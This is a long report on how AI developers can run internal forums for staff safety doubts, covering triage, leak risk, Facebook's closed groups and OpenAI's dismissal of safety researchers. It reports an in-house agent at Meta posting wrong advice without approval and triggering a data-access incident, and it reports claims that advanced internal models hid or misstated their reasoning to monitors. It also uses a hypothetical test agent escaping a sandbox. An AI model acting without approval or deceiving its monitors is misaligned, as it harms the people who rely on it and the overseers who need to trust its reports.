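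A short template can help the triager. A first post only needs to cover three things: what the poster saw, where and when they saw it, and whether anyone has to make a decision soon. Ten compulsory fields would put off someone with a hunch, who may be the only person to have noticed anything. The template also shouldn't ask posters to rate seriousness, since someone who wants attention will choose the top rating.

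A separate channel for technical risk makes triage easier because jokes and complaints about the office go elsewhere. Suppose it receives 100 of the 500 posts, including nine of the ten serious ones. The same reader would pass on about 13 posts, of which 64% are serious. But if nobody reads the general channel for safety doubts, the tenth serious post is lost, and the average number of misses rises from one to almost two. Someone still has to check the general channel and move serious posts to the separate one. For most large developers this is probably worth the trouble.

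Banning anonymous posts may not make a forum more civil. Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, analysed 532,197 comments on 1,612 online petitions and found that named commenters were more aggressive than anonymous ones. People who sign an angry petition may want others to see their name, so the result may not hold for engineers discussing a sandbox. Anonymous posts do make it harder to ask the author a question, so the company should use a tool that lets the triager reply without learning who wrote the post.

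Votes are a bad way to rank technical risks, because most voters haven't seen the evidence and early votes can start an information cascade. They are useful for choosing which questions an executive answers at a staff meeting. A company could hide reaction counts on risk posts until the triager has sorted the posts. It could also replace the thumbs-up with a button marked "I have seen this too" that requires a date and a log line, so that a higher count means more evidence.

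### AI agents in the forum

AI tools now write posts alongside colleagues. *Anthropic's @Claude Enters Workplace As A Slack Channel Coworker* (Montti, 2026) describes Claude Tag, a product that lets staff call on Claude inside a Slack channel, where it remembers conversations and takes on work. Executives are also pushing staff to move from private messages to public channels so that agents can read everything, according to Mint's *Why your boss wants to make sure AI can read your Slack messages*. Wade Foster, chief executive of the automation company Zapier, held a contest among his executives to send the highest share of messages publicly. He reached 79%, and his chief marketing officer reached 98%.

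That makes more facts searchable. But Mint also notes that colleagues will leave more messages unread, many of them written mainly for bots. An engineer could post a worrying log to the whole company without any person reading it.

In March 2026, an AI agent's reply to a technical question led to a security incident at Meta. An employee had asked the question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted its answer without the engineer's approval, according to The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, which drew on internal messages and an incident report. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for nearly two hours engineers could access sensitive company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest level, according to The Decoder's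 *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. The company said that nobody had mishandled user data and that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the access.

Meta's spokesperson stressed that the agent had only answered a question. In a statement quoted by Landymore in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, the spokesperson said the employee who followed the advice knew it came from a bot, because a footer identified it as one and the employee's own reply in the thread showed that they knew. The spokesperson added that further checks by the employee would have prevented the incident. That may be true, but a correct label still did not stop a technically skilled employee from acting on bad advice.

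The question at Meta was an ordinary technical one, but in a thread about a safety doubt, an agent could do more lasting damage by wrongly dismissing a log as harmless. It can answer within seconds, so its reply may well be the first in the thread. A company can reduce the risk by requiring a named employee to approve anything an agent posts in a risk thread, and by never counting an agent's reply as the outcome of the thread. Agents are better suited to finding earlier threads about the same server, because a person can open the links and check them.

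Employees can also use AI to write their own posts, which makes a weak suspicion look like a thorough report. Stenberg faced this problem at curl and required reporters to declare on a form whether they had used AI. LWN reported that people answered honestly for three or four reports, then stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day, and shaming them publicly helped only a little. The project stopped paying bug bounties in January 2026. Its maintainers concluded that rewards gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

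Employees don't get a bounty for each post and can't return under a new name, so a developer's internal forum should get less noise than curl's bug bounty did. A company could still recreate the incentive to post too much by praising whoever raises the most risks. Rejecting everything written with AI would be a mistake. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* records that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to fixes. The triager should ask for the original log and judge that.

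### Formal routes have noise too

A formal route discourages idle posts but still receives many reports that lead nowhere. The largest set of figures comes from NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026*, which covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. The data come from NAVEX's customers, and because NAVEX sells reporting software and benchmarking services, it has a commercial interest in showing that hotlines are busy and useful. The benchmark excludes organisations that received fewer than ten reports in the year.

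The median organisation received a record 1.65 reports per 100 employees. At that rate, a developer with 3,000 staff would get about 50 a year, compared with 6,000 posts in the invented forum. At the median organisation, investigators found 44% of allegations at least partly correct. Some reports were trivial, and over the years organisations have logged complaints about feral cats in the car park and too few snacks in the breakroom.

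The 44% median somewhat overstates the share of reports that investigators confirm, because NAVEX excludes cases that closed for lack of information. If one case in five ended that way, investigators would have confirmed only about 35% of the total. Rates also varied widely between organisations, from 8% to 83% even after excluding the top and bottom tenth. ASIC (2025), Australia's corporate regulator, which unlike NAVEX does not sell hotlines, also found large differences between companies.

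Across all organisations, investigators substantiated 69% of allegations about product quality and safety but only 16% of those about retaliation. The low rate doesn't prove that the other 84% were false, because a manager's reason for refusing a promotion is harder to demonstrate than a fault in a product. Neither category matches a doubt about an AI model, although a doubt backed by a log of a broken safeguard is probably closer to a product complaint.

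Investigators substantiated 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones at the median organisation. They substantiated 60% of reports that arrived outside the hotline and web form, mostly in person, compared with 39% from the web and 33% from the hotline. One likely reason is that someone taking a report in person can ask questions straight away. Only 31% of anonymous reporters at the median organisation returned to the system to follow up, so investigators often had only the first message to work with.

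The median time to close a case also rose, from 21 days to 28. NAVEX suggests several possible causes, including more complex cases and people having to check AI analysis, but its data can't show which is right.

AI-written complaints give reviewers more to read. *Strategies for managing the use of AI in employee disputes* (Gordon, 2026), a lawyer's account, describes long, legalistic submissions that often contain few facts. *Employee AI claims are here*, by the law firm Thrings, cites a grievance letter that relied on nine legal cases, seven of which the AI tool had made up. Thrings warns that UK employers still can't dismiss a complaint just because AI wrote it. Kingsley Napley (2026), another law firm, advises employers to meet the employee first and ask them to explain in their own words what happened, what worries them most and what outcome they want. The complaint often turns out to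 be narrower than the document suggests. The employer then writes down what it will investigate and shares that with the employee. For a twelve-page report about a sandbox, the same conversation could take ten minutes and leave the reviewer with only one log to read.

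## Limiting leaks without closing the discussion

A reviewer on a formal route reads an engineer's log in private. If the engineer posts the same log in an open forum, perhaps 3,000 employees can see it, and any of them can photograph the screen. Leaders who find an internal post in a newspaper are often tempted to close the forum. Closing it would keep some dangerous details from leaking, but it would also hide the log from a colleague who could explain it.

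### What a leak can expose

A leaked post does the most direct harm when the weakness it describes has not been fixed. In the sandbox example, Maya Ortiz needed until March 10 to check four other sandboxes with the same firewall rule. Anyone outside the company who read the log before then would know which server to try.

Staff also discuss how models work, which competitors would like to know. Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied design details from an employee forum, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, but staff had described some of the technology on the less protected forum.

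Posts can contain personal data too. Frances Haugen, a product manager, left Facebook in 2021 with thousands of internal documents. News organisations received copies with the names of users and junior employees blacked out (Fortune, 2021), but a less careful leak would have exposed those names.

A sentence such as "we knew about this in May" can become an admission in a lawsuit. A half-tested claim can also mislead the public. A suspicion that an engineer considers 10% likely to be right could easily become a headline about an escaped agent, and few readers would see the correction.

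Other leaks mainly embarrass the company. When Facebook's chief technology officer asked staff what was slowing them down, one replied that the company rewarded people who fixed spectacular failures more than people who prevented them. Nearly 900 colleagues liked the reply, which later came out with Haugen's documents, according to New America's *Meta's Missteps*. The criticism was useful and gave attackers nothing. According to a 2021 slide in the same papers, most of Facebook's safety systems worked much less well outside the US, partly because they lacked software for languages other than English. Someone planning to spread abuse could use that information. A company that treats both documents as equally sensitive will hide a lot of criticism for no gain in security.

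### Fifty readers or three thousand

Suppose *n* employees can read a post, and each of them independently leaks it with probability *q*. The chance that all of them keep it to themselves is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance of a leak is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| Readers | Leak chance if *q* is 0.1% | Leak chance if *q* is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 39% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 99.8% | 45% |
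| 68,000 | Almost 100% | 99.9% |

Even very trustworthy people will probably leak something if there are enough of them. But nobody knows *q*, and the table shows how much the chance of a leak depends on it.

The model also assumes that readers decide independently, which they don't. People tend to become willing to leak at the same time and for the same reason, such as a scandal or a decision that many of them find reckless. Suppose nine posts in ten have no chance of leaking, while each reader has a 1% chance of leaking the tenth. The average chance per reader is still 0.1%, but a post picked at random with 3,000 readers now has only a 10% chance of leaking. Cutting the readers to 50 lowers that to about 4%, but a post that people do want to leak still has about a 40% chance of leaking.

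Leaks of different posts aren't independent either, because one person can leak many posts together, as Haugen did. A small group may also include the people who care most about the subject.

The content of a post matters more than the number of readers. Suppose a leaked status update would do one unit of damage, while a leaked list of the commands for getting out of the sandbox would do 100. If *q*, the chance that any one reader leaks a post, is 0.1%, the expected damage from showing the update to 3,000 people is 0.95 units. The expected damage from showing the commands to 50 people is 4.9 units, about five times as much. The company could safely be more open with the update and should probably be stricter with the commands.

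### Facebook closes its integrity groups

Facebook, now Meta, used to be unusually open with its staff. Former employees cited in Business Report's *This is how Facebook whistle-blower Frances Haugen took documents from Facebook* said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, trusted employees with corporate secrets and severely punished anyone who broke that trust. Much of the discussion took place on Workplace, an internal version of Facebook. Staff who did not work on *integrity*, the company's name for making its services safer, could read many of the groups that discussed it.

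The Wall Street Journal based a series of articles on Haugen's documents, which included internal research suggesting that Instagram could harm some young users. In October 2021, Facebook made some of the integrity groups private. It removed people from the groups if their work was unrelated to safety and security, according to TechSpot's *Facebook just leaked its plans to stem its steady stream of leaks* (2021).

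*Facebook makes internal forums private amid leaking scandal* (Smith, 2021) reports that an engineering director told staff that leaks about integrity had increased and that outsiders were taking the material out of context. A spokesman said that Facebook had planned the change for months. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook restricts employee access to some internal discussion groups*, the company said that leaks hurt morale and could endanger employees who worked on sensitive subjects.

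In a memo published in *Meta goes into lockdown* (Heath, 2021), Andrew Bosworth, a senior executive about to become chief technology officer, gave staff a broader argument for closed groups. The company had grown from 17,000 employees at the end of 2016 to more than 68,000, so he argued that a random post was now less likely to help whoever came across it and more likely to confuse them. In a closed group, people could write less carefully because their readers already knew the background. He feared that without such groups, everything would be open "but nobody is talking".

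This is partly persuasive, because an engineer who has to explain every log to 68,000 people may not bother to post it. Bosworth also thought that asking for access was a small burden, but people can't ask for logs they don't know exist.

Most of the employee comments that Heath read under the announcement were critical of the change, although people content with a decision have less reason to comment. A senior engineer warned that the rest of the company already understood integrity work poorly and that isolating it would make products less safe. Others predicted more leaks from disillusioned colleagues who saw only part of the picture. Some staff took the opposite side. The Washington Examiner's *Facebook becomes more secretive in wake of leaks* cites internal comments in which one employee suggested publicly shaming leakers without naming them.

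Facebook introduced a list called the Integrity Umbrella, which gave just over 6,000 people automatic access to the private groups. Others could fill in a form to request access for a specific reason. In the simple model with *q* at 0.01%, reducing the readers from 68,000 to 6,000 usefully lowers the chance of a leak from 99.9% to 45%. With *q* at 0.1%, the same reduction makes almost no difference. Several employees pointed out that the list would not have stopped Haugen, because she worked in the integrity division.

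There is some evidence that Facebook's precautions against leaks limited what its researchers could share. Shortly before an internal research summit that November, its lawyers and communications staff withdrew two talks for fear of leaks, one about coping as a researcher at a company with constant bad press and the other about efforts against hate speech and bullying. The company put ten of the 70 talks it had already approved through a second, stricter review. Senior leaders also delayed integrity research by asking for extra reviews before researchers could share it, even in private groups. Some researchers had to separate what their data supported from their opinions, a requirement that would improve most research reports.

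None of this shows that Facebook missed a safety problem because the groups were closed. Showing that would require finding a problem that an excluded employee could have solved, and excluded employees usually don't know they missed anything. Matt Perault, a former policy director at Facebook, called the policy "totally prudent" but expected it to make decisions worse.

Leaks from Meta continued in 2025. Baio's *Mark Zuckerberg whined about leaks at Meta as company promised firings* reports that Zuckerberg told staff the company tried to be open "and then everything I say leaks", and that a memo threatening to fire leakers also leaked. Meta also hid vote counts and turned off comments in its staff question sessions, according to Android Central's *Meta issues a stern warning to employees about leaks*. These changes made it harder for employees to see how many colleagues shared a question.

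Growth alone probably doesn't explain the increase in leaks. According to Heath, Zuckerberg's weekly all-staff meetings rarely leaked until around 2016. If a meeting of 17,000 employees had a 10% chance of leaking, a meeting of four times as many equally trustworthy employees would have a 34% chance. For the chance to reach 95%, the average employee would also have to be about seven times as likely to leak. Reporters were paying Facebook much more attention by then, but Bosworth wrote that the company had also lost some of its good faith.

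### Why staff talked to Axios

On November 24, 2026, Axios published Mills's report on employees' doubts about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of its more than two dozen sources said the most advanced internal models hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or gave them a false account of it. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models inside the companies or stop training new ones.

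Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profits first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security.

Openness may cause such leaks, because if thousands of employees can read about an unreleased model, a reporter who asks enough of them will find someone willing to talk. The other explanation is that staff go to the press when they think internal channels don't work. The complaint about executives fits this second explanation better, but it doesn't show that the people who spoke to Axios had raised their doubts internally and received no answer. Workers may also use several channels at once, like those in the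 Irish Times article who appealed to executives while colleagues organised in private chats.

Haugen's case supports both explanations. Facebook's open groups gave her access to the documents, but in Tech Policy Press' *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ reporter Jeff Horwitz reflect*, she recalled contacting Horwitz on the day the company dissolved its Civic Integrity team. Closing the groups earlier might have reduced the number of documents she could collect, but it might also have given her another reason to contact him.

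A company can test explanations for leaks without identifying who leaked. For each safety doubt that appears in the press, it can check whether anyone had raised it internally and whether a decision owner had answered. Suppose staff raised 200 doubts in a year, half of which were answered within a week, and eight of the 200 leaked. If four of the eight were among those answered within a week, answering doubts quickly seems to make little difference to leaks. If only one was, doubts without a quick answer seem more likely to leak. The company should compare doubts of similar seriousness, because serious ones take longer to answer and interest reporters more.

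If product plans and office gossip leak as often as safety doubts do, the forum probably leaks regardless of subject. When a company closes a group, it can also compare the change in leaks on that subject with the change in leaks from groups that stayed open. If the closed group's leaks don't fall, the restriction isn't working, or it has made the remaining readers more willing to talk.

Most companies will have too few leaks to draw a firm conclusion. They should start by answering doubts better, because this helps with safety even if it has no effect on leaks.

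### Restricting details and keeping the problem visible

When a doubt involves something sensitive, the company should first tell all staff that the problem exists. It can do this within an hour, before anyone has decided who may read the log:

> A test agent appears to have reached the internal package server on March 2. We have stopped all runs in that sandbox. Maya Ortiz has the log. If your team saw unexpected traffic from that server between March 1 and March 3, please contact her today, even if you already have an explanation for it.

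The network engineer can answer this without seeing the log. The post would still embarrass the company if a newspaper printed it, but an attacker couldn't learn from it how the agent got through. If the server's name alone would help an attacker, the post can describe the kind of system instead, although fewer teams will then recognise it.

Next, someone has to sort the details by how much harm an outsider could do with them. A single label such as "confidential" is too blunt, because one thread may contain both a harmless date and a working attack. For the sandbox, the access tiers might look like this:

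| Content | Who can read it | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|
| That the problem exists, who owns it, and the outcome | All staff | No restriction |
| Log lines and the details of the firewall rule | Named readers from every team that may know something | March 10, when the checks on the other sandboxes should be complete |
| The exact commands for getting out | The people fixing the sandbox and an independent reviewer | When a retest shows that the commands no longer work anywhere |
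| How the model itself is built | Staff who need it for their work | At a review every three months |
| Names of people who may have made a mistake | The investigators | Usually never |

Anthropic made a similar distinction when it gave METR's staff access close to that of its own employees. It told employees to share information with METR except in categories such as model architectures (the models' internal designs), according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. An outside evaluator can therefore learn much about the company's safety work without seeing its most valuable designs. But some safety doubts concern the design itself, for instance when a new architecture makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, so someone independent still needs access to those designs.

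Sensitive documents have to be labeled as such, so that staff don't have to guess. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. They complained that they never received a written explanation of which information it was, though OpenAI called its policies clear.

The company should choose readers by role rather than department. Facebook built its list from the organisation chart, which favoured people in integrity and closely related teams. A sandbox problem may need someone from networking, who would not be on a list of safety staff. If twelve teams each name two people, the log has 24 readers and, with *q* at 0.1%, about a 2.4% chance of leaking. These readers should search their own team's records and be able to bring in a colleague the same day. Anyone else can ask for access. The owner should answer within one working day and explain any refusal.

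Every restriction also needs an end date and the name of the person who can extend it. Otherwise the log will probably stay closed for years, because nobody gains much from reopening it. To extend the restriction, the named person should have to write a sentence explaining what harm remains. If they do nothing by March 10, the log should open to all staff automatically. These rules shouldn't apply to personal data or instructions for making weapons, which can stay dangerous indefinitely.

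Finally, the company should publish a summary for all staff once a month, and sooner when a serious matter closes. It can list each restricted problem, what reviewers found, who decided what to do, and which restrictions remain. With 3,000 readers, the summary may well leak, so the writers should assume it will and leave out anything that would be dangerous in public, but they should not omit a decision merely because it would look bad. Staff who can see that someone examined a concern have less reason to take it to a reporter, and a reporter who gets the summary will learn the outcome as well as the concern.

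### Regulators and lawsuits

A company can generally forbid staff to give its documents to a newspaper, but it can't use a confidentiality rule to stop them reporting possible crimes to the authorities. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for example, bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations to it, and SB 53 protects certain reports about AI risks. Haugen gave documents to both the SEC and The Wall Street Journal, according to Whistleblowing International Network's *Big Tech Accountability Depends on Better Protection for Whistleblowers*. Fox Business reported that she sought the SEC's whistleblower protection. An employee who goes only to the press usually has much less legal protection.

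Each restricted document should state plainly that the restriction does not limit anyone's right to report to a public authority. If staff see only "do not share outside this group", some will reasonably think they can't share the document with regulators.

Restricting who can read a forum does little to keep its messages out of a lawsuit. In a US civil case, a court can make a company hand over relevant messages from closed channels as well as open ones, and the company generally has to keep such messages once it expects to be sued. Employees know this, so they may avoid writing down a doubt or word it so vaguely that nobody can check it.

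Six weeks after Haugen's leak, Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects such as children and harassment, and suggested involving lawyers, according to *Meta suppressed children's safety research, four whistleblowers claim*. Involving lawyers can keep some communications out of court, because the law protects confidential requests for legal advice. In AFP's *Former Meta researchers*, six current and former Meta researchers alleged that lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed safety research.

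One dispute concerns two Meta researchers' April 2023 interview with a German family about virtual reality. A Washington Post article reprinted by LeadingAge Ohio reports their claim that their boss ordered the deletion of the recording and written notes of what a teenager had told them about a younger sibling. The internal report mentioned that German parents and teenagers feared grooming by strangers but left out the teenager's account of what had happened, so a colleague reading it would have no specific event to investigate.

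Meta disputes the allegations. In a statement quoted in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (Savage, 2025), its spokeswoman said they relied on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative" and that Meta had no blanket ban on research about children under 13. Savage, one of the former researchers, told senators that this was untruthful, as did her former colleague Sattizahn in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025). Privacy law can require a company to delete some data about children, so a deletion alone doesn't prove that anyone was hiding a danger.

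Engineers can be legally cautious and still describe a safety doubt precisely. "The sandbox let one request through at 02:14 on March 2, and we don't yet know why" is safer and more useful than "We were negligent about the sandbox," which is a legal conclusion the engineer probably isn't qualified to draw and doesn't help anyone find the fault. Lawyers can check the wording of the summary for all staff, but they shouldn't alter the original log or the engineer's first post. Both should stay in the restricted record so a reviewer can compare them with the summary and ask about anything missing.

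## Keeping people willing to speak where they can be seen

Posts usually carry the engineer's name, however carefully they are worded, and some engineers will decide that posting to the log isn't worth the trouble. Lawyers and managers call it a *chilling effect* when people keep quiet because they fear the consequences of speaking. It can happen even at a company that has never punished anyone for speaking up, because staff have to guess what will happen to them.

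### What a visible post can cost, and what it can protect

The manager who built the sandbox will read the post, and managers tend to take concerns less well when they are raised in public. The head of a team the engineer hopes to join next year may read it too. Security staff may ask whether the engineer should have copied those log lines into a company-wide channel. The post also stays searchable, so a false alarm could hurt the engineer's reputation for years.

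The engineer will probably turn out to be wrong, too. They put the chance that the agent was looking for a way out at 10%, and if such estimates are accurate, nine out of ten posts like this one will have an innocent explanation. A company that wants to hear about 10% risks is asking people to raise concerns in front of their colleagues and be wrong most of the time. People who expect this to be held against them will wait until they are surer, perhaps until after the launch.

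But an audience can also protect the engineer. If they tell only their manager about the log and lose their place on the team a month later, nobody else knows enough to ask whether the two events are connected. If 300 people have read the post, some may notice the sequence, and the manager knows this. The post also records when the engineer raised the problem and in what words, which makes it hard for anyone to claim later that they never heard about it.

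Witnesses offer less protection against small penalties. Colleagues will notice if the engineer disappears, but probably not if the engineer gets duller assignments or a slightly worse appraisal. Those who do notice also have to be willing to speak up, and they may be as afraid as the engineer was.

### Anonymity, audience and the feeling of safety

*How anonymity and visibility affordances influence employees' decisions about voicing workplace concerns* (Mao and DeAndrea, 2018) tested how the design of an online platform affects people's willingness to criticise their organisation. The researchers ran an experiment with 300 college students and repeated it with 260 people from the general population. Some participants considered a platform that made users verify their identity, and others considered one that didn't. The researchers also varied whether a small or a large group would see the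 concern.

People thought the platform without identity checks was safer and more effective, and they were more willing to use it. They also preferred the smaller audience on all three counts. In both experiments, people thought a larger audience would make a complaint less effective, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

Participants said what they would do, which is easier than doing it, and students have little experience of criticising an employer. The experiments also could not show whether a large audience makes a concern less effective. Extra readers may add little to a complaint about an organisation, but an engineer with an unexplained log may need to reach the one person who knows about the firewall. Even so, some engineers will probably keep a doubt to themselves if a company-wide channel is the only place to raise it.

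Ellmer and Reichel's study of staff surveys seems to conflict with this, because visible comments encouraged people to speak, but those comments were anonymous. Employees may well like seeing what others think but dislike being seen themselves. If so, a forum could show every post to everyone and let people post anonymously.

People also keep quiet because they expect nothing to happen. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to OpenAI on October 29, 2026, about two employees who had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. They gave the warning months before the Hugging Face attack. According to the letter, which cites The New York Times, executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that account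 is right, a colleague who heard about the exchange could feel safe speaking up and still see no point in repeating the warning.

Formal routes can frighten people as well. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, studied reprisal among its own staff in 2018 and found that some employees who had raised differing views believed that doing so had harmed their careers. This doesn't prove that managers retaliated, because people who file objections sometimes get poor appraisals for other reasons. But colleagues deciding whether to file will hear these stories and can't check them. A formal route can limit who reads a submission, but the readers usually include someone with power over the submitter's work.

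### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which examined the attack from outside. Wang was a program manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

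All three had expressed alarm in public. The blogger thezvi quotes a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had also shared a proposal by Ryan Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, in a Slack channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist. Greenblatt wanted companies to avoid new model designs that would write down less of their reasoning, because researchers read that reasoning to catch misbehaviour.

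On September 1, The Information published an article claiming that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique of this sort. OpenAI began investigating the leak. According to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

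| | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, including through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | He had permission, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details |
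| Wang | She opened an executive's e-mail | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting; she had asked IT to remove it, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes |

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies published on October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of the article and said they had followed the working norms of the time. They wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and that if conduct that was normal the month before was now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." They asked the company to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Korbak wrote in his own post that he believed OpenAI had dismissed him for raising concerns about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI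 defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

OpenAI replied the next day. In a note that Financial Express reprinted, its research leaders said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that an investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the letter. They said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reported that OpenAI also said the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

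### What outsiders can and cannot check

Neither side disputes that the researchers had criticised the direction of AI development, that Korbak and Balesni had used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, or that Wang had access to an executive's inbox. OpenAI said it had no problem with Wang's access itself. It also said that Signal was unapproved, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

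OpenAI has not published its findings, so outsiders can't tell what sensitive information the researchers mishandled, if any, or whether a written rule covered it at the time. The deleted messages, which might have cleared or incriminated the researchers, can't settle the matter either. Balesni's Slack post shows that he raised the issue of monitoring in front of senior people, but not why he lost his job.

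Some circumstances favour OpenAI. According to the researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition to pace AI development. If signing were enough to get someone dismissed, far more than three people would have lost their jobs. This doesn't rule out retaliation, because a company could still dismiss a few prominent critics to deter others.

OpenAI also has good reasons to be strict about secrets. On October 13, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* also describes staff who had complained since before ChatGPT's launch that outsiders could get at the company's technology too easily, so some of the pressure for tighter rules came from employees. None of this shows that the three researchers broke a rule.

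The researchers' version is plausible too. Dismissing the main contact for an outside investigation a month after it embarrassed the company would look suspicious even if the company had a sound reason. thezvi notes that Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, says the company dismissed him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. Aschenbrenner also says OpenAI told him exactly which action it dismissed him for, and thezvi thinks this made the company look worse. A company could conclude from such a case that it should explain less, but colleagues can learn what to avoid even from a reason they think is unfair.

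In their October 29 letter, the House Democrats asked for answers by November 13 on what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They also asked Sam Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. Such a promise would reassure some staff, but it would not have resolved this dispute, because OpenAI could make it and still maintain that the researchers had mishandled other information.

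On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations to assess its models from inside the company, which partly meets the letter's first recommendation. But the assessors have no access to Slack and can talk only to certain people, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of the four, Apollo Research, can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. An engineer who mentions a faulty sandbox to Apollo can't be sure that anyone outside will hear about it, so it would help to tell Apollo which log to ask for.

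### Why onlookers go quiet whatever the true reason

An employee watching a dispute can choose to keep quiet without deciding who is right. Suppose an engineer puts the value of getting a doubt examined at 1 unit and the harm of losing their job at 50. They will post only if they think the chance of losing their job over the post is below 1 in 50.

They used to put that chance at 0.5%. Then the company dismisses an outspoken colleague without a convincing explanation, and the engineer thinks it equally likely that the colleague broke a serious rule or that the company was punishing criticism. In the first case the engineer's own risk is still 0.5%. In the second they now put it at 5%. The average is

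0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 5% = 2.75%,

so the engineer keeps the log to themselves. The true reason for the dismissal appears nowhere in the calculation. The company could have been entirely in the right and still lost the report.

A partial explanation could be enough if people find it credible, because it doesn't have to convince the engineer completely. If *x* is the probability the engineer gives to punishment for criticism, their risk is 0.5% + 4.5% × *x*, which falls below 2% once *x* is less than a third.

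Unclear rules can silence even someone who believes the company. An engineer may be certain that the colleague broke a rule but not know which one. If they think posting a log carries a 2.5% chance of accidentally breaking the same rule, they will stay silent too. Repeating that nobody gets dismissed for raising concerns won't help, because this engineer already believes it.

We don't know how many people at OpenAI reasoned like this. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that colleagues had said they were afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns, but he has an interest in the claim, and frightened colleagues are the most likely to confide in him. Wang feared employees would be too scared to tell auditors what was really going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. OpenAI said staff debate safety every day, often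 in highly critical terms. Both accounts could be true, since people may argue freely about research on Slack and still avoid anything that involves an outsider.

### Writing down what people may share

The cheapest remedy is a rule that people can apply without asking a lawyer. It should name the material, the people who may receive it and the tools for sending it. For an outside investigation of the sandbox, it could be this short:

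> You may tell METR's investigators anything about the request on March 2 except the commands that got the agent through. Use our shared Slack channel or company e-mail, not Signal or any other app that deletes messages. If you are unsure, ask Dana Ruiz, who will reply in writing the same day. We will not discipline anyone for following her answer.

With a rule like this, an argument about Signal could be settled in a minute. The last two sentences matter most, because nobody can write rules for every case. Korbak and his colleagues said that OpenAI was developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and a company dealing with its first incident of that size could hardly have had them ready. A named person can decide the cases the rules don't cover, and the written answer protects the employee if someone later takes a stricter view.

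A new rule should apply only from the day staff receive it. The company should also say what happens after an honest mistake. OpenAI's leaders promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of those, but an employee can't tell from the promise whether using the wrong app is a mistake or a breach of trust. It would be more useful to tell staff that a first accidental violation leads to a conversation and a correction.

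Rules can be clear and still be bad. A company could, for example, explicitly forbid staff to discuss anything technical with outsiders. Someone who doesn't write the rules should check whether they allow the conversations that outside evaluators need to have with staff.

### Anonymous posts and joint posts

Anonymity helps most when many people could have written the post. Suppose a post relies on a log that only three people can read. One of them has complained about the sandbox before, so the manager thinks this person is four times as likely to be the author as either of the others, which is a 4 in 6 chance, or about 67%. If the manager is wrong, the person who complained before gets blamed for someone else's post.

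If 40 people had read the log, the chance that the same critic was the author would be only 4 in 43, or about 9%. The person running triage can protect the author by opening the log to more teams before putting the question to the whole company. This won't work if the log is too dangerous to share, and distinctive phrasing can identify the author however many people have read the log.

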